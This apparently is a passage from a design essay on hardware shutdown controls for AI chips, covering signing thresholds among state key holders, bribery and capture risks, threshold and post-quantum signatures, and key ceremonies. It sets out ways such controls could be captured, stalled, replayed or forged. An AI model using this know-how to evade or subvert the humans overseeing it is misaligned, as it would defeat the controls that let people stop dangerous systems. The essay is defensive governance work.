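If the five holders are independent, requiring three signatures instead of one is well worth it. The chance that a majority is captured is less than 1%, and only 1% of needed stop orders fail. Requiring a fourth signature makes it much less likely that enough holders are captured, but about 8% of needed orders then fail. If all five must sign, about 40% fail.

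The last column no longer treats the holders' risks as independent. It adds a 2% chance of a common-cause failure, a single event that compromises or disables several holders at once. Here the event captures all five, perhaps because they bought their key-storage devices from the same supplier or came under the control of the same alliance. For the 3-of-5 rule, the total risk becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00856, or about 0.028, more than three times the original.

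Requiring more signatures does little to reduce the risk of capture. Moving from 3-of-5 to 5-of-5 lowers it only from 2.8% to 2.0%, while raising the chance that a needed order fails from under 1% to 41%. Keeping the 3-of-5 rule and halving the chance of a shared failure would lower the risk of capture to about 1.8%, without making the holders harder to reach. Designers might do that by choosing holders who use different suppliers and answer to different political authorities.

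The percentages are invented, but the pattern is general. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) shows mathematically that as members' errors become perfectly correlated, a committee of any fixed size acts like a single member, whatever threshold it uses. Li and Hai also collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. Models from different families still made many of the same mistakes, with an average correlation of about 0.6 in the hidden scores used to model their votes. Across the range of correlations they measured, a committee of unlimited size whose members were each right 80% of the time would still err 21% to 90% as often as a single member.

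Governments' mistakes may be more or less alike than language models' mistakes are. The result would apply more directly if the key holders used AI to assess the evidence. Several samples from the same model made nearly identical errors, so five governments that consulted the same model could easily all make the same mistake.

### Weighted votes and votes within blocs

With weighted votes, some key holders have more votes than others. Suppose state A has three votes, four other states have one each, and a stop order needs five of the seven votes. An order still needs at least three signatures, as under the 3-of-5 rule, but one of them must be A's.

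If each state again has an independent 10% chance of capture, the chance of losing enough keys to authorize a shutdown falls from 0.86% to 0.52%. But the chance of reaching enough holders in an emergency also falls, from 99.1% to 89.7%, mostly because no shutdown can be authorized when A is unavailable. These figures also leave out A's ability to use its veto to protect any project it wants.

If State A gives its three votes to three different officials, they are still better counted as one holder with three votes. Aarne and Petrie consider splitting votes like this, but expect governments to make their representatives vote together, in which case the split would not spread the risk.

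Nested thresholds require enough members within a bloc to agree, and then enough blocs. Suppose nine states form three blocs of three. A bloc signs when two of its members agree, and an order to shut down or throttle the chips takes effect when two blocs have signed. Four states can then authorize an order if two come from each of two blocs, but five cannot if three are in one bloc and one is in each of the others. This may be hard to defend to the five states, since they are a majority.

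If states are captured independently of one another, nesting protects less than a simple majority. When each state has a 10% chance of capture, an attacker gets at least two members of any given bloc with probability 0.028, and at least two blocs with probability 0.0023. The probability of capturing a 5-of-9 vote is 0.0009.

The answer changes when members of a bloc tend to be captured together. If each bloc also has a 2% chance of an event that captures all three of its members, the risk is about 0.0065 for the nested rule and 0.0086 for 5-of-9. Once one bloc has been captured, an attacker facing the 5-of-9 rule needs any two of the other six states. Under the nested rule, the attacker needs two from the same bloc, which is harder. *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems* (2021) cites earlier research showing that direct majority voting becomes less effective when voters' decisions are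 positively correlated. Nesting helps only if the blocs match the groups of states that are likely to be captured together. If a treaty put close allies in different blocs, it could have the drawbacks of nesting and little of the benefit.

### Weighing wrongful against blocked shutdowns

To choose k, a designer has to decide how bad it would be to approve a stop order when the agreed grounds don't exist, and how bad it would be to reject one when they do. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out how to choose k for a committee whose members sometimes approve bad projects and reject good ones. Here the projects are proposed stop orders.

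Their answer depends on a ratio, β:

β = (chance that a proposed order is unjustified × harm of a wrongful shutdown) ÷ (chance that it is justified × harm of a blocked shutdown)

Raising the threshold from k to k + 1 changes the result only when exactly k holders would have signed. The designer therefore compares the probability that exactly k holders would sign a justified order with the probability that exactly k would sign an unjustified one. If the first divided by the second is less than β, the designer should raise the threshold. The best k is the lowest one for which this ratio is at least β.

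In the example with five independent holders, each signs a justified order with probability 0.9. Suppose each signs an unjustified one with probability 0.1, because only a captured holder would do so. For k = 3, the two probabilities are 0.0729 and 0.0081, which gives a ratio of 9. For k = 2 the ratio is 1/9, and for k = 4 it is 729. The best rules are therefore:

- 2-of-5 if β is between 1/729 and 1/9;
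- 3-of-5 if β is between 1/9 and 9;
- 4-of-5 if β is between 9 and 729;
- 5-of-5 if β is above 729.

Suppose unjustified orders are ten times as common as justified ones. If a blocked shutdown would do five times as much harm as a wrongful one, β is 2 and requiring three signatures is best. If it would do a thousand times as much harm, because the AI system could kill a great many people, β is 0.01 and two signatures are better. If a wrongful shutdown would do five times as much harm as a blocked one, β is 50 and the rule should require four. Requiring all five is best only if β is more than 729. Adding the 2% common-cause failure hardly changes these thresholds, because it adds about the same risk to every rule.

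Sah and Stiglitz also show that a larger committee should have a higher threshold, but that the threshold should rise more slowly than the membership. When the two kinds of individual error are equally likely, the threshold should rise by about half as much, so a 3-of-5 group that gains two members should become 4-of-7. If the 3-of-5 group instead gained one member and kept its threshold at three, the chance of an attacker capturing enough keys would nearly double, from 0.86% to 1.6%.

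But they assume that members want the same thing and differ only in judgment, which is a poor description of rival states. Suppose a stop order targets the chips of one of the five holders, and that holder always refuses to sign. If each of the other four signs with probability 0.9, the order goes through 95% of the time under a 3-of-5 rule, 66% of the time under a 4-of-5 rule, and never under a 5-of-5 rule. If the target has an ally that also always refuses, the 3-of-5 figure drops to 73% and a 4-of-5 order becomes impossible too. Low thresholds therefore look better when a holder may refuse in order to protect itself.

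The risk of bribery seems at first to favor requiring every key holder to sign. *A Capture Theory of Committees* (Name-Correa and Yildirim, 2016) models an outsider who pays committee members to approve a project. The best defence in the model is to require every member's approval and to appoint enough members that bribing them all costs too much. The number needed grows with the outsider's potential gain. If all members are equally easy to bribe, a gain four times as large requires about four times as many members. In one of the paper's examples, which assumes that members vary widely in a particular way, it requires only twice as many, because the outsider has to bribe even the most honest member.

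The economist Ernesto Dal Bó showed that an outsider can cheaply capture a committee that votes publicly and doesn't require unanimity. The outsider offers each member a large payment that is due only if that member's vote is decisive. If everyone then votes as asked, no single vote is decisive and the outsider owes nothing. Key holders should therefore care whether outsiders can see who signed.

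All this protects against someone bribing key holders to authorize a wrongful shutdown. But a developer might also bribe holders to block a needed one. This takes only one refusal under a 5-of-5 rule, but three under a 3-of-5 rule.

Even honest key holders need time to agree. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analyzed this problem in their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. The chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* compares the harm a person expects from other people's decisions with the effort of reaching agreement. As more people must agree, the expected harm falls, reaching zero when everyone has a veto, but the effort rises. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two.

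The difficulty of reaching agreement rises most sharply near unanimity, because no signer can be replaced. Under a 4-of-5 rule, if one state demands trade concessions in return for its signature, the others can usually turn to the fifth. Under a 5-of-5 rule they have to bargain, and the most stubborn state may get the most. *On the Optimal Majority Rule* (Compte and Jehiel, 2010) reaches a similar conclusion from a model of a committee that votes on one proposal after another. Unanimity makes an acceptable proposal so hard to find that the delay becomes harmful, while too low a threshold lets bad proposals through.

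Buchanan and Tullock acknowledge in *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, that if bargaining were the only cost, one person should decide everything. That is the case for giving the switch to a single cabinet secretary. But they accept near-unanimity where a group decision could severely harm someone. Their example is a town that wants to change the permitted use of a piece of land and may need nearly all the neighbors to consent.

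The owner of a data centre worth billions of dollars could fairly make the same argument against a low threshold for stop orders. But the town can leave the land as it is while the neighbors argue. The argument for near-unanimity is strongest when doing nothing is tolerable, and it may not be tolerable when a dangerous AI system is already running.

Buchanan and Tullock conclude that a group shouldn't use the same rule for every kind of decision. The designer of a chip scheme can likewise set a separate threshold for each type of governance command. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, every approver must sign a new ruleset, but a majority could be enough to extend the life of the old one.

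## Choosing the signature method and what the chip checks

If a treaty requires approval from three of five key holders, the chip needs a way to verify that three have approved. With separate signatures, each holder signs with their own key and the chip counts the signatures. Alternatively, each holder can keep a piece of a single private key. To sign, they either combine the pieces or compute a threshold signature, which is a joint signature produced without any piece leaving its holder.

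### Counting separate signatures

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, of their series on the guarantee processor, give a short program for counting signatures on an update. It takes four inputs: the new firmware, a list of signatures labelled with the signers' names, a table of authorized signers and their public keys, and the number k. It then works as follows:

1. Compute a digest of the firmware with SHA-256, a standard hash function that turns any file into a 256-bit number.
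2. Start with an empty set of valid signers.
3. Take the next signature. If the signer's name is not in the table, skip it.
4. If that signer is already in the set, skip it.
5. Otherwise, look up the signer's public key and check the signature against the digest. If it passes, add the name to the set.
6. If the set now holds k names, accept the firmware. Otherwise return to step 3, and reject the firmware if the list runs out.

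Suppose the rule is 3-of-5, the holders are A to E, and a command arrives with six signatures: a valid one from A, a copy of it, one from a stranger, a faulty one from B, and valid ones from C and D. The program counts A, skips the copy and the stranger, rejects B's signature, then counts C and D. It accepts the command after four signature checks. The program would still count a valid signature from B if one came later in the list.

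A designer would need to fill three gaps in this program. It checks that the names differ but not that the keys do, so a holder with two entries in the table could count twice. It doesn't limit the length of the list, so someone could keep the processor busy with thousands of faulty signatures in B's name. It also checks only that the holders signed this particular file, so if a stop order doesn't state which chips it covers and when it expires, someone could save it and send it again years later.

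Each type of command can have its own threshold, which only requires giving the program a different k. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for a new version of the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a setting within an agreed range. An update can also change the table of signers if enough current signers approve it.

### Splitting one key into shares

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for splitting a secret in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points fix a straight line but one point doesn't. Suppose the private key is 5, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Someone picks a random slope, here 3, and uses the line

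f(x) = 5 + 3x (modulo 17)

where "modulo 17" means dividing by 17 and keeping the remainder. Holder 1 gets f(1) = 8, holder 2 gets f(2) = 11 and holder 3 gets f(3) = 14. The key is f(0), the point where the line starts.

Holders 1 and 2 see the line rise by 3 in one step, so they go back one step from 8 and get 5. Holders 1 and 3 see it rise by 6 in two steps, which is also 3 per step, so they get 5 the same way. Holders 2 and 3 see a rise of 3 in one step and go back two steps from 11, which also gives 5.

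Holder 1 learns nothing about the key from the 8 alone. The key could be 0 with a slope of 8, 1 with a slope of 7, and so on. Each of the 17 possible keys fits exactly one slope, and every slope was equally likely, so no amount of computing power can reveal the key from this share. To require three holders instead of two, the scheme replaces the line with a curve that has an x² term, which takes three points to determine. In general, a k-of-n scheme uses a polynomial whose highest power is k − 1.

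Shares like these are useful for backups, but rebuilding the key is a poor way to sign stop orders. Whoever collects the shares, or has broken into the computer that rebuilds the key, can copy the key and sign anything else alone. A 3-of-5 scheme could become 1-of-1 the first time the holders used it, with no visible change on the chip.

### Creating a key that nobody has seen

The person who picked the line also knows the key. Distributed key generation removes that person. Each holder picks a random line of its own, keeps one point on it and sends one to each of the others. Each holder then adds up its three points, modulo 17:

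| Line | Point for holder 1 | Point for holder 2 | Point for holder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder 1 picks 9 + 4x | 13 | 0 | 4 |
| Holder 2 picks 6 + 10x | 16 | 9 | 2 |
| Holder 3 picks 7 + 6x | 13 | 2 | 8 |
| Total, modulo 17 | 8 | 11 | 14 |

The shares are the same as before, because the three lines add up to 5 + 3x. But nobody has seen the 5, because getting it directly would mean adding 9, 6 and 7, and each holder has kept its own starting number private.

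The chip also needs a public key. In a toy version, the public form of a secret number is the remainder when 8 raised to the secret number is divided by 103, so a secret of 5 gives 14. Each holder publishes the public form of its own starting number, in this case 76, 9 and 72. The product of these three numbers also leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 103, so everyone can work out the public key without learning the private key.

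Holders can also use the public forms to catch cheating. Holder 2 publishes 9 for its starting number and 93 for its slope. Holder 1 received a 16 from holder 2, so it checks that 8 to the 16th power leaves the same remainder as 9 × 93. Both leave 13, so the point is on holder 2's line.

With numbers this small, anyone could try every power of 8 until they got 14. Real systems use secrets of about 76 digits, and points on an elliptic curve instead of powers of 8.

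### Signing while the shares stay apart

FROST is a widely studied way to sign with such shares. Its specification is *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024), also known as RFC 9591. FROST produces Schnorr signatures, whose formula uses only multiplication and addition once the signer has chosen its random numbers.

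Recovering a shared key also takes only multiplication and addition. For holders 1 and 3, the sum is 10 × 8 + 8 × 14 = 192, which leaves 5 modulo 17. The multipliers, 10 and 8, depend only on which holders are signing. Holder 1 can therefore multiply its own share by 10 to get 12, and holder 3 can multiply its share by 8 to get 10, and the two results add up to the key. They can't simply send these numbers to each other, because then both would know the key. Instead, each hides its number behind a random one:

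1. In round one, each holder picks two secret random numbers and sends their public forms to a coordinator.
2. The coordinator sends both holders the command and the full list of public forms.
3. In round two, each holder mixes its two random numbers into one, using a multiplier that depends on the command and the list. Suppose holder 1 gets 9 and holder 3 gets 4.
4. From the published values, each holder works out the public form of 9 + 4, which is 30.
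5. Each holder hashes the 30, the public key and the command to get a number called the challenge. Suppose it is 2.
6. Holder 1 sends 9 + 2 × 12, which is 16 modulo 17. Holder 3 sends 4 + 2 × 10, which is 7.
7. The coordinator adds these and gets 6 modulo 17. The signature is the pair (30, 6).

To check the signature, the chip computes the same challenge, 2. It raises 8 to the 6th power and divides by 103, which leaves a remainder of 9. It then multiplies 30 by the square of the public key, 14, and divides by 103, which also leaves 9. The remainders match, so the signature is valid, and nobody has assembled the private key.

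The chip would run the same check on a signature from one person. One version of FROST produces signatures that any device built for Ed25519, a common signature scheme, can verify. Petrie's security blocks use ECDSA, a different elliptic-curve scheme, which also has threshold versions.

Mixing two random numbers protects against a forgery attack that worked against earlier threshold Schnorr schemes. The holders must delete those numbers after signing, because reusing them can let other participants recover the key.

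The coordinator learns no secrets and can't forge a signature, even with the help of k − 1 holders. But it can stall the signing, and so can any holder in the chosen group. If the coordinator picks three of five holders and one sends a bad number or nothing, the attempt fails, even if the two holders left out were willing to sign. The coordinator can identify who sent a bad number, drop that holder and start again. Two saboteurs among the five can spoil at most two attempts this way if the other three are honest. Separate signatures avoid these restarts because the chip can accept any three valid ones that arrive.

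Connolly and colleagues leave key generation out of the protocol, but for reference they include a version in which a trusted dealer creates the key and hands out the shares. If a government used that version, the dealer could sign stop orders alone, so a shutdown scheme would also need distributed key generation.

### Chip area and checks per command

For a 3-of-5 rule, the methods compare as follows:

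| | Separate signatures | Reassembled key | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public keys on the chip | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Signature checks per command | At least 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Party who could sign alone | None | Whoever assembles the key | None, if no dealer made the key |
| Signature identifies the signers | Yes | No | No |
| New holder possible with hardwired keys | Only by passing on an old key | Yes | Yes, by resharing |

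A threshold signature saves little chip area. A security block can check three separate signatures one after another with the same circuit, so the extra area is mainly for more public keys and a counter. An uncompressed ECDSA public key takes 512 bits. Four more keys would add about 2,000 bits, which at roughly one transistor per bit would use about 5% of the 40,000 transistors Petrie allows for a block. A guarantee processor, which runs ordinary programs, could easily handle the extra checks.

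The holders' signing workload is a bigger problem. Each security block needs its own signed nonce, so a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would need 20 billion signatures a day if they renewed twice daily. Each participating holder would have to make about 230,000 signatures or signature shares a second. Threshold signing doesn't reduce that number, and it adds messages between the holders.

The signers could avoid most of the work of signing each nonce separately by signing one digest that covers all the nonces from a data centre. Each block would then also need a hash circuit to check that its nonce was included. A stop order is easier because thousands of chips can check the same signed message.

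### Finding out who signed

After a wrongful shutdown, people will want to know who ordered it. With separate signatures, anyone with the public keys can check years later which keys signed a saved command. A holder could deny signing only by claiming that someone else had used its key. Showing that a holder did not sign is harder, and Petrie and Aarne think it would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains that holder's private key.

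The FROST signature (30, 6) could have come from any two of the three holders, so it doesn't show which two signed. During signing, the coordinator can check who contributed and keep a log. Ethereum IPTF, which publishes designs for institutions that use the Ethereum blockchain, includes such a log in its guide to shared custody of digital assets. But k holders who wanted to abuse their power could sign in private without keeping a log.

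Holders 1 and 3 could even frame holder 2. They know two points on the line, so they can work out that holder 2's share is 11 and produce a contribution that passes the check for holder 2. A log that authenticates each holder's messages would make this harder, but the signature arithmetic alone does not prevent it. With separate signatures, no group of holders can work out anyone else's private key from their own keys.

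Hiding who signed might make bribery harder, since Dal Bó's scheme depends on seeing how members voted. But a holder who wants the money can still let the briber check that it took part, by showing its signature share and the messages from the signing. Being able to trace a stop order to its signers seems more useful than this limited secrecy.

### Replacing holders under the same public key

Threshold signatures have a clearer advantage when the public key is hardwired into the chip. With separate hardwired keys, the only way to replace a holder is to pass its private key to a successor. An old holder that keeps a copy can continue casting that vote for as long as the chips last. With a threshold signature, the remaining holders can create new shares of the same key (resharing).

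Suppose holder 4 replaces holder 3 in the two-of-three example. For holders 1 and 2, the multipliers that recover the key are 2 and −1. Holder 1's share of 8 becomes 16, and holder 2's share of 11 becomes −11, which is 6 modulo 17. These add up to the key, 5, modulo 17. Holder 1 picks a random line starting at 16, such as 16 + 2x, and holder 2 picks one starting at 6, such as 6 + 5x. Holders 1, 2 and 4 each receive one point from each line and add the two values to get their new share.

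The lines add up to 5 + 7x modulo 17, so the new shares are 12, 2 and 16. The private key is still 5 and the public key is still 14. Nothing changes on the chips, and nobody has seen the private key.

Old and new shares don't work together. If holder 3 combined its old 14 with holder 2's new 2, the result would be 12 instead of 5. Ethereum IPTF recommends refreshing shares this way even when the holders stay the same. A thief who steals one share in January and another in June can't combine them if the holders reshared in March.

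But two old shares still produce the old key, which still works. If holder 3 keeps its 14 and finds a forgotten backup of holder 1's 8, it can sign anything. In a 3-of-5 scheme, at least three holders must destroy their old shares, including every backup, so that too few remain to produce the key. The four remaining holders can protect themselves from a departing one that keeps its share if they reliably erase their own, but proving that no copy survives is much harder. If old shares leak and the public key is hardwired, the holders can't revoke the key.

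The new holders can also have a different threshold. If the old holders pick curves instead of lines, they can turn a 2-of-3 scheme into a 3-of-5 one, and the chips will accept its signatures without an update. The same flexibility makes threshold signatures difficult to inspect. If a chip counts separate signatures, an inspector can find the five public keys and the rule that three must sign. But a threshold public key looks the same whether five states share the private key or one official holds all of it, so a state that didn't take part in generating the key would have to trust those that did.

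Each threshold also needs its own split key. If stop orders need three signatures and new rulesets need four, the holders must manage two sets of shares, and the chip must check each command against the right public key. If one key served both, any three holders could sign a new ruleset.

Separate signatures therefore look better for a guarantee processor, because it has room to check them, an authorized update can replace the table of holders, and outsiders can inspect the rule. Threshold signatures suit a hardwired security block, where replacing holders matters more than knowing who signed. The choice of signature method doesn't settle who may approve replacing a holder.

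### Quantum-resistant signatures

A large enough quantum computer could break ECDSA, Ed25519 and FROST by working out the private key from the public key, even for full-size keys. An attacker who recovered a single threshold key this way could issue licences for every chip that relied on it. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the attacker would have to recover three separate keys, but that adds little protection if recovering each one takes only a day.

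In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its final plan for replacing these algorithms, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). The plan deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at all approved key sizes after 2030 (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026). Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding security features to leading AI chips could take one to four years. If designers started in 2027, the chips would arrive between 2028 and 2031 and might run for another five years, so an ECDSA key hardwired today would be a poor choice for them.

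Hash-based signatures are one replacement. In the simplest kind, a holder picks two secret random numbers, one for "stop" and one for "run", and publishes a hash of each. To order a stop, the holder reveals the "stop" number. Anyone can hash that number and check that the result matches the published hash, but nobody can feasibly find the number from its hash. Each pair works only once, so practical schemes connect an enormous number of one-time keys to one public key.

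NIST's SLH-DSA standard uses this approach. Its smallest public key is 32 bytes, but its signatures take at least 7,856 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519. Three signatures would still be a small file for a guarantee processor. If each of 10,000 security blocks needed three signatures of its own, the chip would have to receive about 236 megabytes at every renewal.

NIST's ML-DSA standard relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Recovering the private key amounts to solving a large set of equations whose answers are all slightly off. The smallest version of ML-DSA has 1,312-byte public keys and 2,420-byte signatures. Some systems already use ML-DSA to sign software, which is close to what a chip would need.

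Holders could use either standard now if the chip counts separate signatures, but threshold versions are harder to make. A hash scrambles its input, so holders can't hash their shares separately and add the results. They would have to compute the hash together without revealing what went into it, which is slow. ML-DSA's formula looks more like Schnorr's, but its secret numbers must stay small, and multipliers like 10 and 8 make them larger. An ML-DSA signer also throws away results that might leak information about the key, which several holders would have to do jointly.

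NIST is now collecting designs. In January 2026 it published the final version of its call for proposals, Brandão and Peralta's *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (2026). The call covers threshold versions of algorithms NIST has already specified, as well as methods it has not. Teams must present a preview before submitting a full package. In the first of three preview rounds, 23 teams sent 26 write-ups, according to *Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop* (2026), a post on the project's forum. The third round includes another 24 scheduled talks, the last on October 13.

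PQShield's *We are speaking at MPTS 2026* lists two of the January previews, Mithril and Hermine. Mithril is a threshold version of ML-DSA, while Hermine builds on a different lattice scheme called Raccoon. The choice matters for chips because one that already checks ML-DSA could accept signatures from a compatible threshold version without change. It would need a different program or circuit to check signatures from a Raccoon-style scheme.

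After the submissions, NIST plans a period of public analysis and a report. Brandão and Peralta say only that this report may recommend further steps, so a chip designer can't count on having a NIST threshold standard soon.

In a July 2026 design for digital-asset custody, each holder signs its approval with any ordinary signature scheme, including ML-DSA or SLH-DSA, instead of using threshold signatures. The required number of holders also use Shamir shares to produce a "seal" tied to that operation. An attacker who stole enough signing keys but none of these shares couldn't make the seal. The holders could switch to a new signature algorithm by changing their keys, without redesigning the protocol.

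The device that checks the seal has to be programmable, because the seal is not an ordinary signature. A guarantee processor might qualify, but a security block with a fixed ECDSA circuit wouldn't. The designer would also have to make sure the chip could check a seal without storing anything its owner could extract and use to make a seal. For a chip that can already count separate signatures, the seal would add protection against stolen keys, but there would be more shares to look after.

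### Allowing for a broken algorithm

Recent discoveries have made it riskier to rely on any single algorithm. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had each discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The mathematics itself is at fault, so a software patch won't remove the weaknesses.

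The companies did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They told the US government about the discoveries, and they say the public faces no immediate threat and NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected. Both are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

A chip designer therefore can't tell whether the weaknesses affect ECDSA or Ed25519. The companies recommend the post-quantum standards because these use different mathematics. That suggests the weaknesses are in the older public-key methods, but this is only an inference. The designer also can't tell how much computing an attack would take. Even a slow attack matters for a chip with a hardwired key, because the attacker may have years to finish it.

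Post-quantum algorithms can fail too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. Researchers found the attack using one of the company's AI models. No systems in use were affected, but a chip maker that had hardwired HAWK would have had a serious problem.

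In November, Anthropic released a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice problem behind ML-DSA. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, estimates that breaking even the smallest version of ML-DSA this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks need much less computation and are still impractical. The new attack has an advantage only when the lattice's degree is extremely large. ML-DSA keeps the degree at 256, as Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*.

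Ryan advises people who already use ML-DSA to change nothing for now but prepare for a possible switch. CIRG expects the attack to improve and recommends using the highest security level each application can support. It also suggests combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and making them easy to replace.

Separate signatures let the holders use different algorithms. In a 3-of-5 scheme, two holders could use ML-DSA, two SLH-DSA and one another algorithm. Someone who broke any one algorithm could forge at most two signatures, and at least three unaffected holders could still sign. The chip would need programs for all three algorithms, which is realistic for a guarantee processor.

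Petrie would give different security blocks different signature algorithms. That works for licences, because someone who can forge them for a third of the blocks still can't use the chip. It would be dangerous for stop orders, because someone who can forge them for a third of the blocks could stop the chip. A chip that accepts stop orders should require each order to be signed under two algorithms before any block obeys it.

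Petrie also describes a block that uses no cryptography. The factory stores 10,000 random secret bits in it, and each monthly licence must reveal 50 of them, which the block chooses at random. An attacker who had saved about 100 licences might know half the secret bits, and so would have to guess about 25 of the 50 needed for a new licence. At one guess a second, that would take about a year.

Shamir's method could split these secrets among several holders. Combining shares would be much safer here than with a signing key, because the holders would rebuild only the 50 bits they were about to reveal. The factory would still have seen all the bits, so the holders would need to trust it to erase them.

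If the chip's signature algorithm can be replaced, an attacker could try to install a replacement too. If ECDSA signatures authorize the update that removes ECDSA, someone who has broken ECDSA can sign a rival update. The chip therefore needs to leave the factory with a second algorithm for approving such updates. SLH-DSA would suit this job because its security depends on hashes instead of lattices or elliptic curves, and its large signatures hardly matter for an update that the holders may send once in ten years.

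## Creating the keys, signing commands and replacing holders

Key holders need a routine for creating keys, agreeing on the text of a command and replacing holders who leave, whichever signature method the chips check. Nobody has run such a routine for AI chips. The closest working example has protected the internet's address system since 2010, and its operator publishes the scripts, videos and logs.

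### Who holds the internet's root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses computers use. DNSSEC adds digital signatures so a resolver (a server that looks up names for users) can detect a forged answer. The signatures form a chain that starts from a single key pair, the root key. Resolvers that check signatures keep a copy of the public root key, as a chip would keep the public keys of its holders. ICANN, the nonprofit organization that coordinates internet names, manages the root key through a function called IANA.

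IANA keeps the private key in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign with a key without revealing it. The modules are in two guarded buildings, one in El Segundo, California, and one in Culpeper, Virginia. Each site has seven "crypto officers", and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of them to activate a module. The officers have no ties to ICANN or to Verisign, the company that maintains the top level of the address system. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* currently lists 14 officers from 13 countries.

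An officer holds only a metal key. APNIC's *DNS security and key ceremonies* (2021) explains that this key and a second one kept by IANA together open a safe-deposit box inside the building. The box contains a smart card, and three cards activate the module. Every card has the same published PIN, 11223344, so the protection comes from the boxes, the safes and the people watching. Seven other outsiders hold shares of the key that encrypts the backups, and recovering that key after a disaster would take five of them.

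The officers attend "key ceremonies", which take place four times a year and alternate between the two sites. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* requires 13 people: eight staff, three officers, an auditor and someone from Verisign. IANA tries to bring a fourth officer in case one can't do the job. It aims to set each date six months ahead, expects a routine ceremony to last about three hours, and keeps the following day free in case something goes wrong, according to its *Key Signing Ceremony scheduling*.

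### Creating keys for chips

IANA creates a new root key inside a module at a planned, witnessed ceremony. Encrypted copies then travel to both sites in sealed, numbered bags. If staff lose track of a bag on the way, they must treat the key as compromised and never use it. Nobody may put the key into service until every copy has arrived.

If chips count separate signatures, each holder would create its own key in its own module, with the other holders' inspectors in the room. The inspectors need to see that the module generated the key itself, because a key loaded from outside might have copies elsewhere. They also need to record the public key and how many backups the holder makes.

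The public keys then go to the chip factory, where someone could swap one for another. The holders could check for this by reading the keys out of finished chips. Petrie recommends taking apart and imaging a sample of manufactured chips to look for unauthorized changes, and the same inspection could check keys hardwired into the circuit.

Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that a stolen key affects only one batch. With five holders and 20 batches, there would be 100 keys to create and guard. The holders could create all of them in one ceremony, but each holder would have to store its 20 keys separately to get the benefit, because a thief who reached a module containing all 20 might take them as easily as one.

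### What a command must contain

A signature protects only what the signed file contains. If the file contains the word "stop" and nothing else, whoever has it can choose which chips to stop and when. A command should have at least six fields:

| Field | Example | Abuse or error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | The 4,000 chips on list 7, with the list's digest | Someone collects signatures for one data centre and uses them against a whole country |
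| Action | Slow to 10% of normal speed | Someone turns consent to a slowdown into a full halt |
| Grounds | Article 4(b) of the treaty, with a digest of the evidence | Holders sign for different reasons, or make up a reason afterwards |
| Start | 09:00 UTC on 3 March | Chips stop before a hospital can move its work elsewhere |
| Expiry | 09:00 UTC on 10 March | A stop continues because nobody arranged to end it, or someone uses a forgotten order years later |
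| Serial number | 418 | Someone resends an order that the holders have cancelled |

The holders sign all six fields together, so changing any of them makes every signature fail.

A chip needs both the expiry date and the serial number, although their functions overlap. Suppose the holders discover a mistake on 5 March and cancel order 418 with order 419. On 6 March a rival resends order 418, which hasn't expired. The chip rejects it because order 419, which the chip has already accepted, has a higher number. Petrie's firmware design rejects old licences in the same way. The holders should also limit how far the number can jump. If a typing error produced a valid order numbered 999,999,999, the chips would reject everything the holders sent afterwards.

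The dates are useful only if the chip can track the time. Petrie and Aarne list accurate timekeeping as a requirement for a guarantee processor. Petrie's security blocks count operations and have no clock, so they couldn't enforce either date.

The chip can't evaluate the stated grounds, so that field is for the holders, the chips' owners and any court that later reviews the order. The field is also relevant to a requirement in *flexHEG*, a talk by the researcher David Dalrymple (Davidad), that hardware restrict its owner only under openly disclosed policies. Dalrymple rules out any "secret lever" for shutting down the owner's work. The holders may have to keep some evidence confidential, but they can still publish the treaty article and a digest that fixes which evidence they relied on.

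### Checking the command before signing

Participants in a root key ceremony check that nobody has switched the file submitted for signing. Verisign prepares this file a month or two ahead, according to CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). The signing program displays the start and expiry dates of each signature it is about to make, along with the file's digest as 32 words, one for each byte. For one file in 2022, the list began "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk dinosaur". A Verisign employee proves their identity and reads out the words for the file that Verisign sent, and everyone compares them with the screen.

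This works well for a file that nobody disputes, but everyone is looking at one screen, on a laptop that the operator provides. IANA publishes the laptop's operating system so that outsiders can inspect it. Rival states would probably want more than that, since a rigged display could show an order for 4,000 chips while the module signed one for 400,000. Each holder should therefore check the command on its own equipment:

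1. Compute the digest from its own copy of the file and compare it with the other holders' by voice.
2. Decode the fields with software that its own engineers wrote or inspected.
3. Look up the listed chips in its own copy of the chip registry, to see how many there are, who owns them and what depends on them.
4. Compare the stated grounds with its own evidence.
5. Check the dates, and check that the serial number follows the last one.
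6. Send the file to its own module, confirm that the module shows the same digest, and sign.

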